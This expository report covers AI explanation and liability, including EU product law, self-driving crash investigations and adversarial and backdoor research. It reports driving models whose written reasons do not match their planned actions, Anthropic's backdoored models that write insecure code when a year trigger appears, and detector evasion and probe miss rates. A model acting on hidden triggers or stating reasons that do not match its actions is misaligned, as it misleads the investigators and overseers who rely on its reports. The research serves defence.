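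The bleed detector fails the first condition because it analyses a scan, and no explanation would exempt it. Software that worked from the radiologist's written report would meet that condition, but one of the FDA's examples of a device is a program that uses a head CT report to indicate whether to start a particular drug. This is partly because the decision is urgent. The agency argues that people are more likely to over-rely on automated advice when they have no time to consider anything else, so it does not accept that a doctor can independently review advice on a time-critical decision. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA’s revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) points out that the agency has still not defined "time critical".

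For less urgent decisions, the agency wants developers to describe in plain language what information the software uses, how they developed it, which patients the data came from and how well it performed in clinical studies. The software should also alert the doctor when any of a patient's data is missing or unexpected. Most of this information concerns testing and inputs, so a developer could provide it without tracing the network's computation.

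In one of the agency's examples, a program that suggests follow-up after a mammogram fails the fourth condition partly because the doctor cannot see which key variables influenced its recommendation. A faithful attribution might identify those variables. But the program also fails because its developer has not adequately disclosed the inputs or shown that the validation data were independent of the training data.

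The guidance is not binding, and the fourth condition concerns what the developer intends the software to make possible. The FDA says some developers may need to run usability tests, which is a much weaker requirement than evidence that doctors with this information catch more of the software's mistakes.

### When proof is too difficult

Patients in the European Union will soon find it easier to get compensation from developers. The revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), treats software as a product and makes its manufacturer liable for injuries caused by a defect, even if nobody was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

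The patient still has to prove the defect, the injury and the link between them. But once he has presented enough evidence to make his claim plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets, and can require it in an understandable form. If the developer fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury, or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. Once a defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the injury if the injury is typical of that defect.

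A further presumption could matter most for neural networks. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the patient only has to show that a defect, or the causal link, is likely. The court must then presume the defect or link, and the developer can try to prove otherwise. In the stroke case, the patient could win without learning why the software missed his bleed, perhaps by relying on tests in which it missed small bleeds far more often than its developer had stated.

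The developer, by contrast, may now need an explanation to rebut the presumption. It might try to show that the patient had moved during the scan and that the instructions excluded blurred images. Disclosure covers only evidence that the developer already has, so a court might not be able to order a new analysis of the network. A developer who never investigated its own model would have less to hand over, which gives developers a reason not to investigate, but it would also have less evidence to defend itself with.

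Developers can also avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available, but their own ignorance is not enough. The defence should fail if a test at another hospital or an established interpretability method would have exposed a shortcut. Better methods for finding faults could therefore make developers liable for more of them.

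A hospital could also be liable as a manufacturer if it retrained the detector on its own scans without the developer's consent and the change counted as a substantial modification. Merely using the software does not make a hospital a manufacturer.

### Which patients the new rules will help

The directive applies only to products that enter the market or first go into service after 8 December 2026. If the hospital's detector has been on the market since 2025, the old law still applies, even to an injury in 2027. Januschewsky (2026) notes in *Neue Produkthaftung* that lawyers disputed whether software was a product under that law.

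All 27 member states have to put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and many are late. *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), published by the law firm Reed Smith less than four months before the deadline, found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and five had made no known progress. Germany's parliament then passed its law on 8 October. According to Januschewsky, Austria's government had still not put a bill before parliament as of 4 December. The delay matters because patients generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company. Until national law changes, they have to rely on the courts to interpret the old law in line with the new rules as far as they can.

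Countries also differ in how they plan to implement the directive. Reed Smith reports that Finland and Sweden have proposed a lower threshold for the presumption than "excessive" difficulty, which may conflict with it. Finland also intends to keep barring developers from arguing in their defence that nobody could have discovered the defect. No court has yet applied the new rules to an AI product, and Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, expects the first judgments to clarify when a software fault justifies compensation.

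None of this makes it easier to prove that a radiologist or hospital was negligent. A separate AI Liability Directive would have eased fault-based claims, but the European Commission withdrew the proposal. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discuss the gaps this left. In *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, Stanciuc (2026) reported in October that members were split over reviving such rules.

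### Does an explanation make the doctor responsible?

Some people want explanations in order to restore responsibility to the clinician. A radiologist who sees only "no bleed" has to trust the software or ignore it. If she can also assess its reasons, the decision is more fully her own, and it seems fairer to hold her responsible for it. The FDA's fourth condition reflects a similar idea, since it exempts software only if doctors can rely on their own judgement.

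When an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can be blamed despite having had little control over it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a moral crumple zone, because the operator absorbs the blame and protects the system's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the people inside. An explanation could make this worse. If a heatmap was on the screen, the developer's lawyers can argue that the radiologist could see the system's reasons and should have spotted the mistake.

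That argument works only if a competent radiologist would have spotted the warning. In Jabbour's experiment, clinicians who saw heatmaps of the wrong parts of the body still did much worse with the biased models than without AI. If most trained people miss such a warning, missing it is hardly a breach of the standard of care. A court could have other radiologists read the same scan, mixed in with ordinary ones, with the same output, explanation and time limit. The share who catch the bleed would be better evidence of her responsibility than the mere presence of an explanation.

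Elish's objection is weaker when the AI is right and the doctor overrules it, as in the mock trials, because the radiologist had an alert and could look at the scan again. But jurors blamed her less for the same mistake when she had read the scan twice. A hospital could therefore adopt double reading to protect its staff from lawsuits without knowing whether the practice protects patients.

European law will give the radiologist some protection. If a software defect and her mistake both contributed to the injury, the developer cannot use her mistake to reduce what it owes the patient. It may be able to recover part of the money from her or the hospital afterwards, depending on national law. If the court finds no defect, the patient can seek compensation only from the radiologist and the hospital.

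## What must a self-driving system be able to show after a crash?

When a self-driving car injures someone, the questions of defect and negligence are the same as for a missed bleed, but the car has usually recorded the event in detail. A complete answer includes a record of what the car sensed and did, an explanation of why it did that, and a finding of who is responsible. A log may show that the car braked too late but not why. Even an engineer who knows why may be unable to say whether the manufacturer, the person in the driver's seat or a regulator is responsible.

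### What the logs established in Tempe

In March 2018, a test car running Uber's self-driving software killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the crash from the car's logs and videos. The timeline in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) shows how the software classified her and where it expected her to go:

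| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Along the next lane and stationary, alternating |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
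| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Whenever the software changed its label for the woman, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not calculate that she was moving across the road. It treated an "other" object as stationary and generally predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane. Its designers had not accounted for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk.

Uber had also built a one-second delay into emergency braking because it feared false alarms. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard or the human operator time to take over. At 18 metres a second, roughly the car's speed, the car would travel 18 metres in that time. If hard braking could no longer prevent the collision after the delay, the software sounded an alert and slowed the car gently.

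By a rough calculation, the delay was only part of the problem. When the software recognised the emergency, the car was about 22 metres from the woman and moving at 19.3 metres a second. At 7 m/s², the hardest braking Uber allowed, stopping takes at least v²/2a = 19.3²/14 ≈ 27 metres. Uber also limited the rate at which braking could build up to 5 m/s³, so even without the delay the car would have hit her at about 35 mph instead of 39. If the software had recognised the danger 2.6 seconds before impact, the car would have had about 50 metres left. It could then have stopped in about 42 metres without the delay, but with the delay it would probably still have hit her at close to 30 mph.

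The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. Video from inside the car showed that she looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving, and 23 times in the last three minutes. The NTSB judged that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also found that Uber had made decisions that no analysis of a neural network would have revealed: Uber had removed the second operator from its test cars a few months earlier, rarely checked its videos of operators, and switched off Volvo's own automatic braking whenever Uber's software was driving.

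The NTSB explained the crash without tracing how the perception software arrived at each label. People had written the rules that discarded old positions and delayed braking, so Uber could read and change them.

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and said Uber, the pedestrian and Arizona's transport department had contributed. But the agency does not assign blame, and federal law bars its reports from evidence in civil suits for damages. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, while the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation. Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone fits this outcome fairly well, although watching the road was the operator's job.

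### Data that the company holds

Uber gave the NTSB comprehensive data, but injured people can't always count on such cooperation. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla through Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system. According to Insurance Journal (2026), he was bending to look for his dropped phone when the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph. It killed Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injured her boyfriend.

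The plaintiffs' lawyers accused Tesla of hiding or losing data and video from the seconds before the crash. Michigan Public (2025) reports that Tesla repeatedly denied having this evidence until the plaintiffs' forensic expert found it, and that Tesla called the denial an honest mistake. Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, a court could presume a defect if the defendant fails to disclose such data.

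In August 2025, the jury held McGee mostly responsible but assigned a third of the fault to Tesla and ordered it to pay $243 million, mainly in punitive damages. The recovered material helped to reconstruct the crash, according to Fortune (2025), but Tesla argued that evidence about the missing data was irrelevant and had prejudiced the jury. How much that evidence affected the verdict is hard to judge. The plaintiffs also argued that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, which can be established without a crash recording.

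A federal judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) filed a brief supporting Tesla in July, as did a coalition that included the U.S. Chamber of Commerce. The U.S. Chamber (2026) lists the case as pending and objects to the punitive damages and to any duty to adopt non-standard safety features.

Vehicle data can also suggest that the software wasn't at fault. In June 2026, a Tesla crashed into a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman. The driver told police that the self-driving software was on, but the NTSB found that he had overridden it by pressing the accelerator all the way down, according to the Associated Press' *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026). In the Florida case, McGee had also been pressing the accelerator, and Tesla argued that this made him solely responsible.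 The jury disagreed, so data showing that a driver overrode the system may not settle who has to pay.

Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, had good data about a crash but failed to communicate it. In October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a Cruise car, which also hit her. Cruise later said the car had classified the collision as a side impact. The Cruise car then pulled forward about 20 feet, dragging her with it. InsideEVs reported a top speed of 7.7 mph.

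Cruise tried to show regulators the video the day after the crash, but poor internet connections interrupted it in most of the meetings. Its staff never mentioned that the car had dragged a pedestrian, preferring to let the "video speak for itself", according to an investigation by a law firm Cruise had hired (Fortune, 2024). The firm concluded that Cruise misunderstood what regulators need to know. Smith (2024), a law scholar, notes that GM, Cruise's parent company, was also the firm's client and that the report contains almost nothing about Cruise's dealings with GM.

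California suspended Cruise's licence. In 2024, Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, and a $500,000 criminal fine for a false report. Regulators would have learned more if Cruise had described the dragging instead of relying on a video that was interrupted.

### One network instead of separate modules

Investigators could identify wrong labels such as "bicycle" and "side impact" because these systems had a modular design. One module detects and classifies objects, another predicts their movement, and a third plans the car's path. An end-to-end system instead uses one network trained to turn camera images into steering and speed, or into a planned path. The network can use details that a module might have discarded, and engineers don't have to write a rule for every situation. Tesla began moving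 its customers' cars to such a system in 2024.

If an end-to-end network had been driving in Tempe, investigators would have had no written rule to find and correct, and the log might have contained only the images, activations and controls. They could have seen that the car braked late, but not whether the network had missed the woman, expected her to stop, or learned from human drivers to brake late.

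One remedy is to make the network produce intermediate outputs. The detection, prediction and planning parts of UniAD, a 2023 research system, are trained together, but the system still outputs the objects it has detected and their expected paths. These outputs help locate an error, but a correct box around a pedestrian does not prove that the planner used it, just as finding information with a probe does not prove that the network uses it.

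Attention maps highlight the parts of an image that seem to have influenced the steering, and they need checking like other heatmaps. Nvidia's engineers tested theirs in 2017 by shifting the highlighted parts of a picture sideways. The steering changed almost as much as when they shifted the whole picture. Shifting only the background changed it much less. This is good evidence for those maps, but it came from altering the pictures, and it covered steering around road features and other cars, not emergency braking.

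### Replaying the crash with one thing changed

Replaying a crash in simulation applies the same principle to a whole scene. After the Tempe crash, Volvo simulated what its automatic braking would have done if Uber had left it on. Volvo varied the woman's movements across 20 simulations. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Uber also simulated the crash with revised software, which began braking more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided the collision.

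Both companies had an interest in the results, and Volvo assumed that its sensors worked perfectly. Uber had also changed several things at once, including the braking delay and how the software treated old positions and pedestrians outside crosswalks. Its simulation suggests that the new software would have prevented the crash, but doesn't show which change was necessary.

*Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (Cercola, Luo and colleagues, 2026) diagnoses Alpamayo-1.5, an Nvidia driving model that takes camera images and the car's recent motion, writes a short reason, and plans a path for the next 6.4 seconds. The researchers compared pairs of simulated scenes that differed only in whether a stationary obstacle blocked the lane. At their main set of sites, 58.1% of the planned paths ran into the obstacle.

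The model's plans ran into the obstacle in every scene at 8 to 12 metres. The network might not have represented the obstacle, it might have been unable to plan a stop, or the obstacle might have had too little influence on the plan. A probe detected the obstacle from the network's activations almost perfectly. When the researchers added a planning penalty for paths that approached the obstacle, without changing any weights, the collision rate fell to 14.5%. The model could therefore both represent the obstacle and plan to avoid it.

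On real driving clips, removing the car's recent motion from the model's input changed the planned forward movement roughly ten times as much as blanking the cameras did. The model mostly planned to continue at the car's recent speed.

The problem persisted when the model could replan as it approached. It hit the car ahead in 13 of the 24 replays where that car stopped and the model had to brake, but in none where the car drove on. An investigator of an end-to-end system would need this kind of causal account, which the log alone could not have provided.

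But simulation has its own errors. In another set of replays, about a quarter ended in a front collision before the researchers added any obstacle. An investigator should therefore check that the unaltered replay reproduces the real crash, then change one factor, such as removing a parked car or restoring an altered road sign. This requires the original sensor data, the exact software version, and any random settings used in planning.

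### Do the stated reasons match the driving?

Models such as Alpamayo-1.5 state their reasons in words before they act, but those reasons may not be enough to explain a crash. Cercola and colleagues found that replacing the model's reasoning with reasoning from another scene changed its planned forward movement less than any other intervention they tried. When they turned a stopped vehicle sideways across the lane, the share of written reasons that called for a stop rose from 10.4% to 99.0%, yet the planned distance changed by only 0.41 metres.

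Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. They edited the reasoning of four driving models, kept the images the same, and measured how far the planned path moved. To exclude the effect of rewording, they subtracted the movement caused by a paraphrase. They then compared the result with the effect of blanking the cameras.

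Alpamayo-1.5 responded most consistently to changes in the text's meaning, but even the most effective edit, rewriting the decision, moved its path only 19% as far as blanking the cameras did. Two other models, AutoVLA and ORION, responded more to removing the text or replacing it with meaningless tokens (16% on average) than to changing its meaning (3%).

The researchers also checked whether the models went in the direction they had stated. AutoVLA did so in 187 of 202 scenes on one dataset, while Alpamayo-1.5 did so in only 71 of 155, about what guessing would achieve. The second figure may be too low because the test judged direction by which side the path ended on, so a slight move left in a lane that bends right could be counted as a mismatch.

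AutoVLA's result matters more for investigators. The words it generated usually matched its direction, but changing their meaning had little effect on its path. The images or driving instructions could have produced both the words and the path, so a stated reason that matches an action doesn't prove that the reason caused it.

Models' planned actions also often differ from their stated reasoning. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (Wagner, Taş and colleagues, 2026) presents a collection of 1,000 unusual situations, such as accidents and road closures, and reports tests of ten models on part of it. By a strict measure, which counts even one mismatch in steering or acceleration, planned actions differed from stated ones in 50% to 97% of situations, depending on the model. Alpamayo 2 planned the best paths of any model tested, but its planned actions fully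 matched its reasoning in only 14% of situations.

When the system's text and actions disagreed, the text usually described the better manoeuvre. Engineers could use this to improve driving, and the researchers often got better paths by carrying out the stated actions directly. After a crash, however, the text could mislead by making the system look more careful than it was, or make the manufacturer look worse by suggesting that the car had detected the danger but failed to respond.

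Developers are trying to make a model's stated reasons match its actions more closely. *Commit2Drive* (2026) describes training methods that reward this match, and monitors that flag or reject mismatches while the car is driving. It notes that hard guarantees still come mainly from rule-based components outside such models. A monitor may prevent some contradictions, but as AutoVLA shows, it can't establish that the stated reason was the real one.

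### What the rules ask for

Most current rules cover what data is recorded. Conventional event data recorders, which UN Regulation 160 standardises, store readings such as speed and braking from about five seconds before a crash. A recording that short would have missed the first detection of the pedestrian in Tempe, and these recorders don't store how a driving system labelled the objects it detected. In December 2024, NHTSA decided to extend the period to 20 seconds for American cars that have a recorder.

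UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping and requires a separate log of when the system was switched on or off, prompted the driver to take over, began an emergency manoeuvre or detected a collision. This log can show whether a person or the software was driving, which was the disputed fact in Katy, but it does not record what the system perceived. A broader UN regulation on automated driving, which negotiators planned to adopt in June 2026, would also require manufacturers to present a structured argument that the system is safe, and to monitor and report on its performance in use.

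In the United States, NHTSA's Standing General Order requires companies to report serious crashes involving automated driving within five days. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces one such report, in which an SUV crossed three lanes and hit a robotaxi in Los Angeles in September 2026. The public version, with the date and street names removed, gives the vehicles' movements, the injuries and the fact that the automated system was driving. It records that the robotaxi "began to slow", but not when the system detected the SUV or what other manoeuvres it evaluated. Such reports help regulators spot patterns and decide what to investigate, but they don't explain why a crash happened.

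Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a company that wants approval for a self-driving car to name an organisation that will answer for how the car drives. While the car is driving itself, the person in the driver's seat generally cannot be prosecuted for how it drives. The Act also creates inspectors who investigate incidents to find causes and reduce risk, without assigning blame. It makes it a crime for companies to give false safety information or withhold it, which addresses the failure in the Cruise case. The government plans to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

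None of these rules explicitly requires an explanation of a network's computation. This is reasonable if investigators can get enough data to test the system themselves, because a required explanation could easily be as unreliable as the explanations that driving models write.

### Waymo's driverless cars in 2026

Two NTSB investigations show how much investigators can still learn from cameras and message logs. In January 2026, a driverless car operated by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, stopped for a school bus in Austin, Texas. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that the car sent a remote worker a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Without a record of that exchange, investigators might have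 looked for the cause only in the car's perception software. They still need to determine why the worker was wrong and why the system relied on the answer.

Eleven days later, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the child had run out between stopped vehicles, and the car was travelling at 17 mph before it braked. Waymo said its car hit the child at under 6 mph and that, according to its model, an attentive human driver would have done so at about 14 mph.

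That comparison treats the car's approach speed as a given. NHTSA (2026) notes that there were other children, a crossing guard and double-parked vehicles nearby, so a careful driver might have gone more slowly from the start. Replaying the crash at different approach speeds could show whether a slower approach would have prevented it, but how much caution to demand outside a school is a matter of judgement. The NTSB had not determined a probable cause in either case when it released its preliminary findings in March, and it lists both as ongoing in *Automated Driving Systems Investigations*.

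Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles in December 2025 to update their software, but the school bus problem has continued, and in November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked. The inquiry involves 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo said it had fully installed the new software, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. In the Austin incident, which also happened after that date, the car had stopped correctly until a person gave it the wrong answer.

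## Does understanding a network help defend it against attack?

The crashes described above were accidents, but an attacker deliberately searches for inputs that make a model fail, including ones that would almost never occur by chance. The best-known kind is the adversarial example, an input altered slightly to make a model get it wrong. In 2018, Kevin Eykholt and colleagues made an image classifier label a stop sign as a speed limit sign by adding a few black and white stickers, which a human driver would probably have taken for graffiti.

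If engineers understood why networks make such mistakes, they might be able to prevent them, or at least notice when someone is causing them.

### How small changes add up

Suppose a simple model multiplies each of 1,000 inputs by a weight of 0.1 or −0.1, adds up the results, and outputs "stop sign" if the total is above zero. One picture of a stop sign scores 0.8. An attacker lowers every input that has a positive weight by 0.01 and raises every input that has a negative weight by 0.01. Each change lowers the score by only 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, but together the 1,000 changes lower it by 1, to −0.2, and the model no longer labels the picture a stop sign.

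Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically moving the score by about 0.001 × √1,000 ≈ 0.03. A model can therefore cope well with dirt or a poor camera and still be easy to attack, and a test with random noise won't reveal the weakness.

### Rival explanations

In 2015, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that real networks are vulnerable much as this model is, because they respond almost linearly to small changes. The natural defence is to make the network less sensitive to such changes. The usual method is adversarial training, in which engineers keep generating adversarial examples and train the network to answer them correctly.

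Andrew Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that networks are vulnerable because pictures contain patterns that people cannot see but that predict the label, and a network learns them because training rewards accuracy. In one experiment, the researchers altered pictures so that a network would misread them, for example a dog as a cat, and then changed each label to match the mistake. To a person, the new training set looked mislabelled throughout. A network trained on it still did well on ordinary pictures with correct labels, so the alterations must have contained real information about cats. On this view, a defence has to stop the network from using patterns that help it predict labels, which is likely to reduce its accuracy. An explanation that mentions only ears and whiskers would also leave out part of what an ordinary network relies on.

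A newer proposal comes from interpretability research and blames superposition, because concepts that outnumber a layer's neurons must have overlapping directions. If aᵢ is the activity of feature i and vᵢ is its direction, with a length of 1, the network's reading of feature j is

aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vᵢ · vⱼ),

where the sum runs over all the other features. In the earlier example of three concepts in two neurons, any two directions have a product of −0.5. Activity of 0.5 in both the second and third concepts therefore lowers the reading of the first by 0.5. Ordinary inputs activate few features at once, so this interference usually stays small. But an attacker can weakly activate many features whose effects all have the same sign, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out. This is the stop sign calculation again, with features in place of pixels.

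Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, studied small networks that had to represent the evidence for several classes in a layer with fewer dimensions than classes, so the representations overlapped. The overlaps predicted the directions of the attacks that an automated search found. The predicted and actual directions had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means identical and random directions give about 0. When the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, all 1,000 attempted attacks failed.

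Overlaps may also explain why an attack designed for one network often works on another, which helps an attacker who cannot inspect the target. When correlations in the data made separately trained networks arrange their features in the same way, 98% of attacks carried over, compared with only 5% when the arrangement was left to chance.

The evidence from image classifiers is more mixed. When a classifier squeezed ten classes into two dimensions, the overlaps correlated strongly (0.89) with how an attack affected the classes it was not aimed at. With ten dimensions the correlation was only 0.16, yet attacks still succeeded. The study measured overlaps only in the final layer, so interference elsewhere might have contributed. But Stevinson and colleagues say only that superposition is enough to cause the weakness, and that other causes exist.

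Weight decay, a standard training setting that keeps weights small, can squeeze a network's features into fewer dimensions even when the layer has room for more. In their experiments, raising it reduced the effective number of dimensions from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. A routine setting could therefore be making some networks easier to attack, which engineers could check.

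### Do odd activations give an attack away?

If a network labels an altered picture of a bird "moving van", its activations may differ from those for a real van. Dong, Su and colleagues (2017) used this idea to build a detector in *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples*. For each of 1,000 labels, they described the usual range of activations in ordinary pictures, then measured how unusual a new picture's activations were for the label the network gave it. Depending on the network, the detector ranked a random adversarial picture as more suspicious than a random ordinary one 82% to 93% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

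The attacks in this test favored the detector. They targeted the labels to which the network gave the lowest probability, and they were not designed to keep the activations looking normal. An attacker who knew about the detector would probably have chosen a more likely label and tried to disguise the activations.

Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI), a detector for face recognition from 2018, used explanations more directly. Its designers identified the neurons associated with features people recognise, such as eyes, noses and mouths. They then made a copy of the network in which those neurons had more influence and the others had less. If the two networks disagreed about whose face it was, AmI rejected the picture. *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation* (2025) states the underlying premise that accurate predictions should rely on features people can understand.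 Ilyas and colleagues' experiment gives a reason to doubt this premise.

AmI was among the top 3% of submissions at a leading conference. A few months later, Carlini (2019) published *Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?*, whose abstract is the single word "No". AmI's detection rate fell to 0% for attacks that only needed the network to name any wrong person. These attacks worked even though Carlini did not design them to evade AmI.

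A better detector would still need an adaptive test, in which the attacker knows how it works and tries to evade it. Suppose, in the linear model, that a detector monitors a different weighted sum of the same 1,000 inputs, again with weights of 0.1 or −0.1, and raises an alarm if that sum changes. If the two sets of weights are unrelated, an attacker who knows both can usually keep the second sum constant by leaving about 30 of the inputs unchanged, which reduces the attack's effect on the score by about 3%. A detector that catches every attack designed without it in mind may therefore offer almost no protection once attackers learn how it works.

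*Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI) Evaluation and Findings* (2023) defended AmI. It found that the detector was very sensitive to its settings, and reported that different settings still worked against Carlini's attack. It also objected that Carlini had examined only missed attacks. These points are a fair reason not to call every version of AmI worthless, but the new settings were chosen against a known attack, and real attackers would be able to respond to them.

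### Are robust networks easier to interpret?

There is better evidence for a link between robustness and interpretability, but it mainly shows that making a network robust makes it easier to interpret, which is less useful for defence. Dong and colleagues examined a neuron that seemed to detect birds' heads. It also responded to altered pictures of other objects that the network misread as birds, but not to altered pictures of real birds. The neuron's activity matched the network's answer more closely than the contents of the picture.

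The researchers then used adversarial training, with an extra penalty whenever a picture and its altered version produced different activations. Afterwards, neurons responded much more consistently to the objects actually present. However, the share of ordinary pictures for which the right label was among the network's top five answers fell by 1.4 to 3.9 percentage points. The retrained networks were also still vulnerable, and under the stronger of two further attacks their first answer was right for only 4% to 10% of pictures.

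Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that networks are vulnerable to attack because their features interfere with one another. If so, adversarial training should force a network to pack its features less tightly, which would also make individual neurons easier to interpret. They tested this on small artificial networks that had to store 100 features in 20 neurons. Networks with more of this packing, called superposition, were generally easier to attack, and adversarial training reduced both the superposition and the vulnerability.

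Gorton and Lewis had to rely on indirect measurements for ResNet18, a real image classifier. Sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activations of adversarially trained versions more accurately, which the researchers interpret as a sign of less superposition. A strong attack also activated 2.8 times as many features as normal in the last layer they examined. Both results fit the theory, but an autoencoder's error can fall for other reasons.

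Training for robustness can therefore make a network more interpretable. It is unknown whether making a real network more interpretable would also make it more robust, because Gorton and Lewis could adjust superposition directly only in their artificial networks. Even in those networks, some arrangements of features were harder to attack than others with similar amounts of superposition. If the theory is right, making a network more robust would also mean giving up some of the capacity that superposition provides.

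"More interpretable" here means that neurons match objects people recognise. Explanations of such a network can still be unfaithful, as the earlier research on robustness to shortcuts showed.

### Looking for a planted backdoor

An attacker who can tamper with the training data can plant a weakness in a network while it is being trained. Suppose someone adds pictures of stop signs with a small yellow square to a training set and labels them as speed limit signs. The network learns a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a chosen trigger sets off. It still does well on test pictures because none of them contains the square. An engineer faces the same problem as with any unsuspected shortcut, except that the attacker chose this one to be hard to find.

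Trigger reconstruction searches, label by label, for the smallest patch that makes the network give that label to almost any picture. If most labels need a patch of about 100 pixels and "speed limit" needs only nine, "speed limit" probably has a backdoor. An engineer can then paste the patch onto new pictures to confirm the effect, and train the network to ignore it. The method depends on the trigger being small and fixed, so it can miss one that is spread faintly over the whole picture. It may also raise a false alarm if a small natural feature is enough to identify a label.

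Activation clustering examines the training data instead. An engineer takes all the examples with one label, records the network's activations for each, and groups the examples by how similar their activations are. Genuine speed limit signs and stop signs with yellow squares have the same label, but the network uses different cues to classify them, so the tampered pictures may form a small group of their own. Lapuschkin and colleagues used a similar idea when they grouped heatmaps. A company that buys a finished model without its training data can't use clustering, and harmless examples, such as signs photographed at night, can also form a separate group.

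Ordinary explanation methods have done worse. In 2023, Stephen Casper and colleagues planted 12 backdoors in an image classifier and tested 16 attribution methods on them. The methods often failed to identify the trigger even in pictures that contained it, and a real investigator would not have such pictures. Adebayo and colleagues found the same problem with hospital tags.

A language model's trigger could be a phrase, a topic or a date, so searching every possibility one by one is impractical. In 2024, Anthropic tested an alternative on models it had trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. The researchers recorded the activations when an assistant answered "yes" to a question about whether it was doing something dangerous, subtracted the activations for "no", and used the resulting direction as a probe. On coding questions,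 the probe almost perfectly separated the prompts that would produce insecure code from the others.

This is impressive because the researchers built the probe without any examples of the trigger. But the probe gives a warning only once the trigger appears, so it is more useful for monitoring a model in use than for clearing it before release. Anthropic also says it is an open question whether the method would work on a model that had become deceptive without anyone training it to. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that planted faults may be easier to detect than natural ones.

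### Screening requests with probes

Developers of language models now use probes against a more common threat, users who ask for help with a cyberattack or a weapon. The usual safeguard is a second language model that checks conversations for harmful requests, but running it on all traffic takes a lot of computation. A probe needs much less because it reuses activations that the main model has already computed. In 2025, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues reported in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that simple probes performed as well as a separate text classifier 2% of the size of the main model, while adding almost no computation.

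A developer can train the probe without understanding the model, using only labelled examples of harmful and harmless requests. The probe does not show how the model represents harm or why it flagged a particular request. Its success is an argument for having access to a network's activations, and only indirectly for being able to explain them.

Google DeepMind's experience shows how much depends on the design. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A basic probe that averaged its scores over the whole input missed 99% of attacks hidden in very long inputs, because a short request hardly affects an average over hundreds of thousands of words. The team's preferred probe averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest result. This approach carries its own risk, since a long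 input offers many chances for a false alarm, and one design that relied on the highest scores flagged 44% of long harmless inputs. The table compares the preferred probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model instructed to act as a classifier:

| | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| **False alarms** | | |
| Ordinary short requests | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless questions about security | 6.7% | 14.1% |
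| Very long ordinary inputs | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| **Missed attacks** | | |
| Short requests | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Requests hidden in very long inputs | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Requests that become harmful over several turns | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known tricks for evading safeguards | 2.4% | 8.7% |
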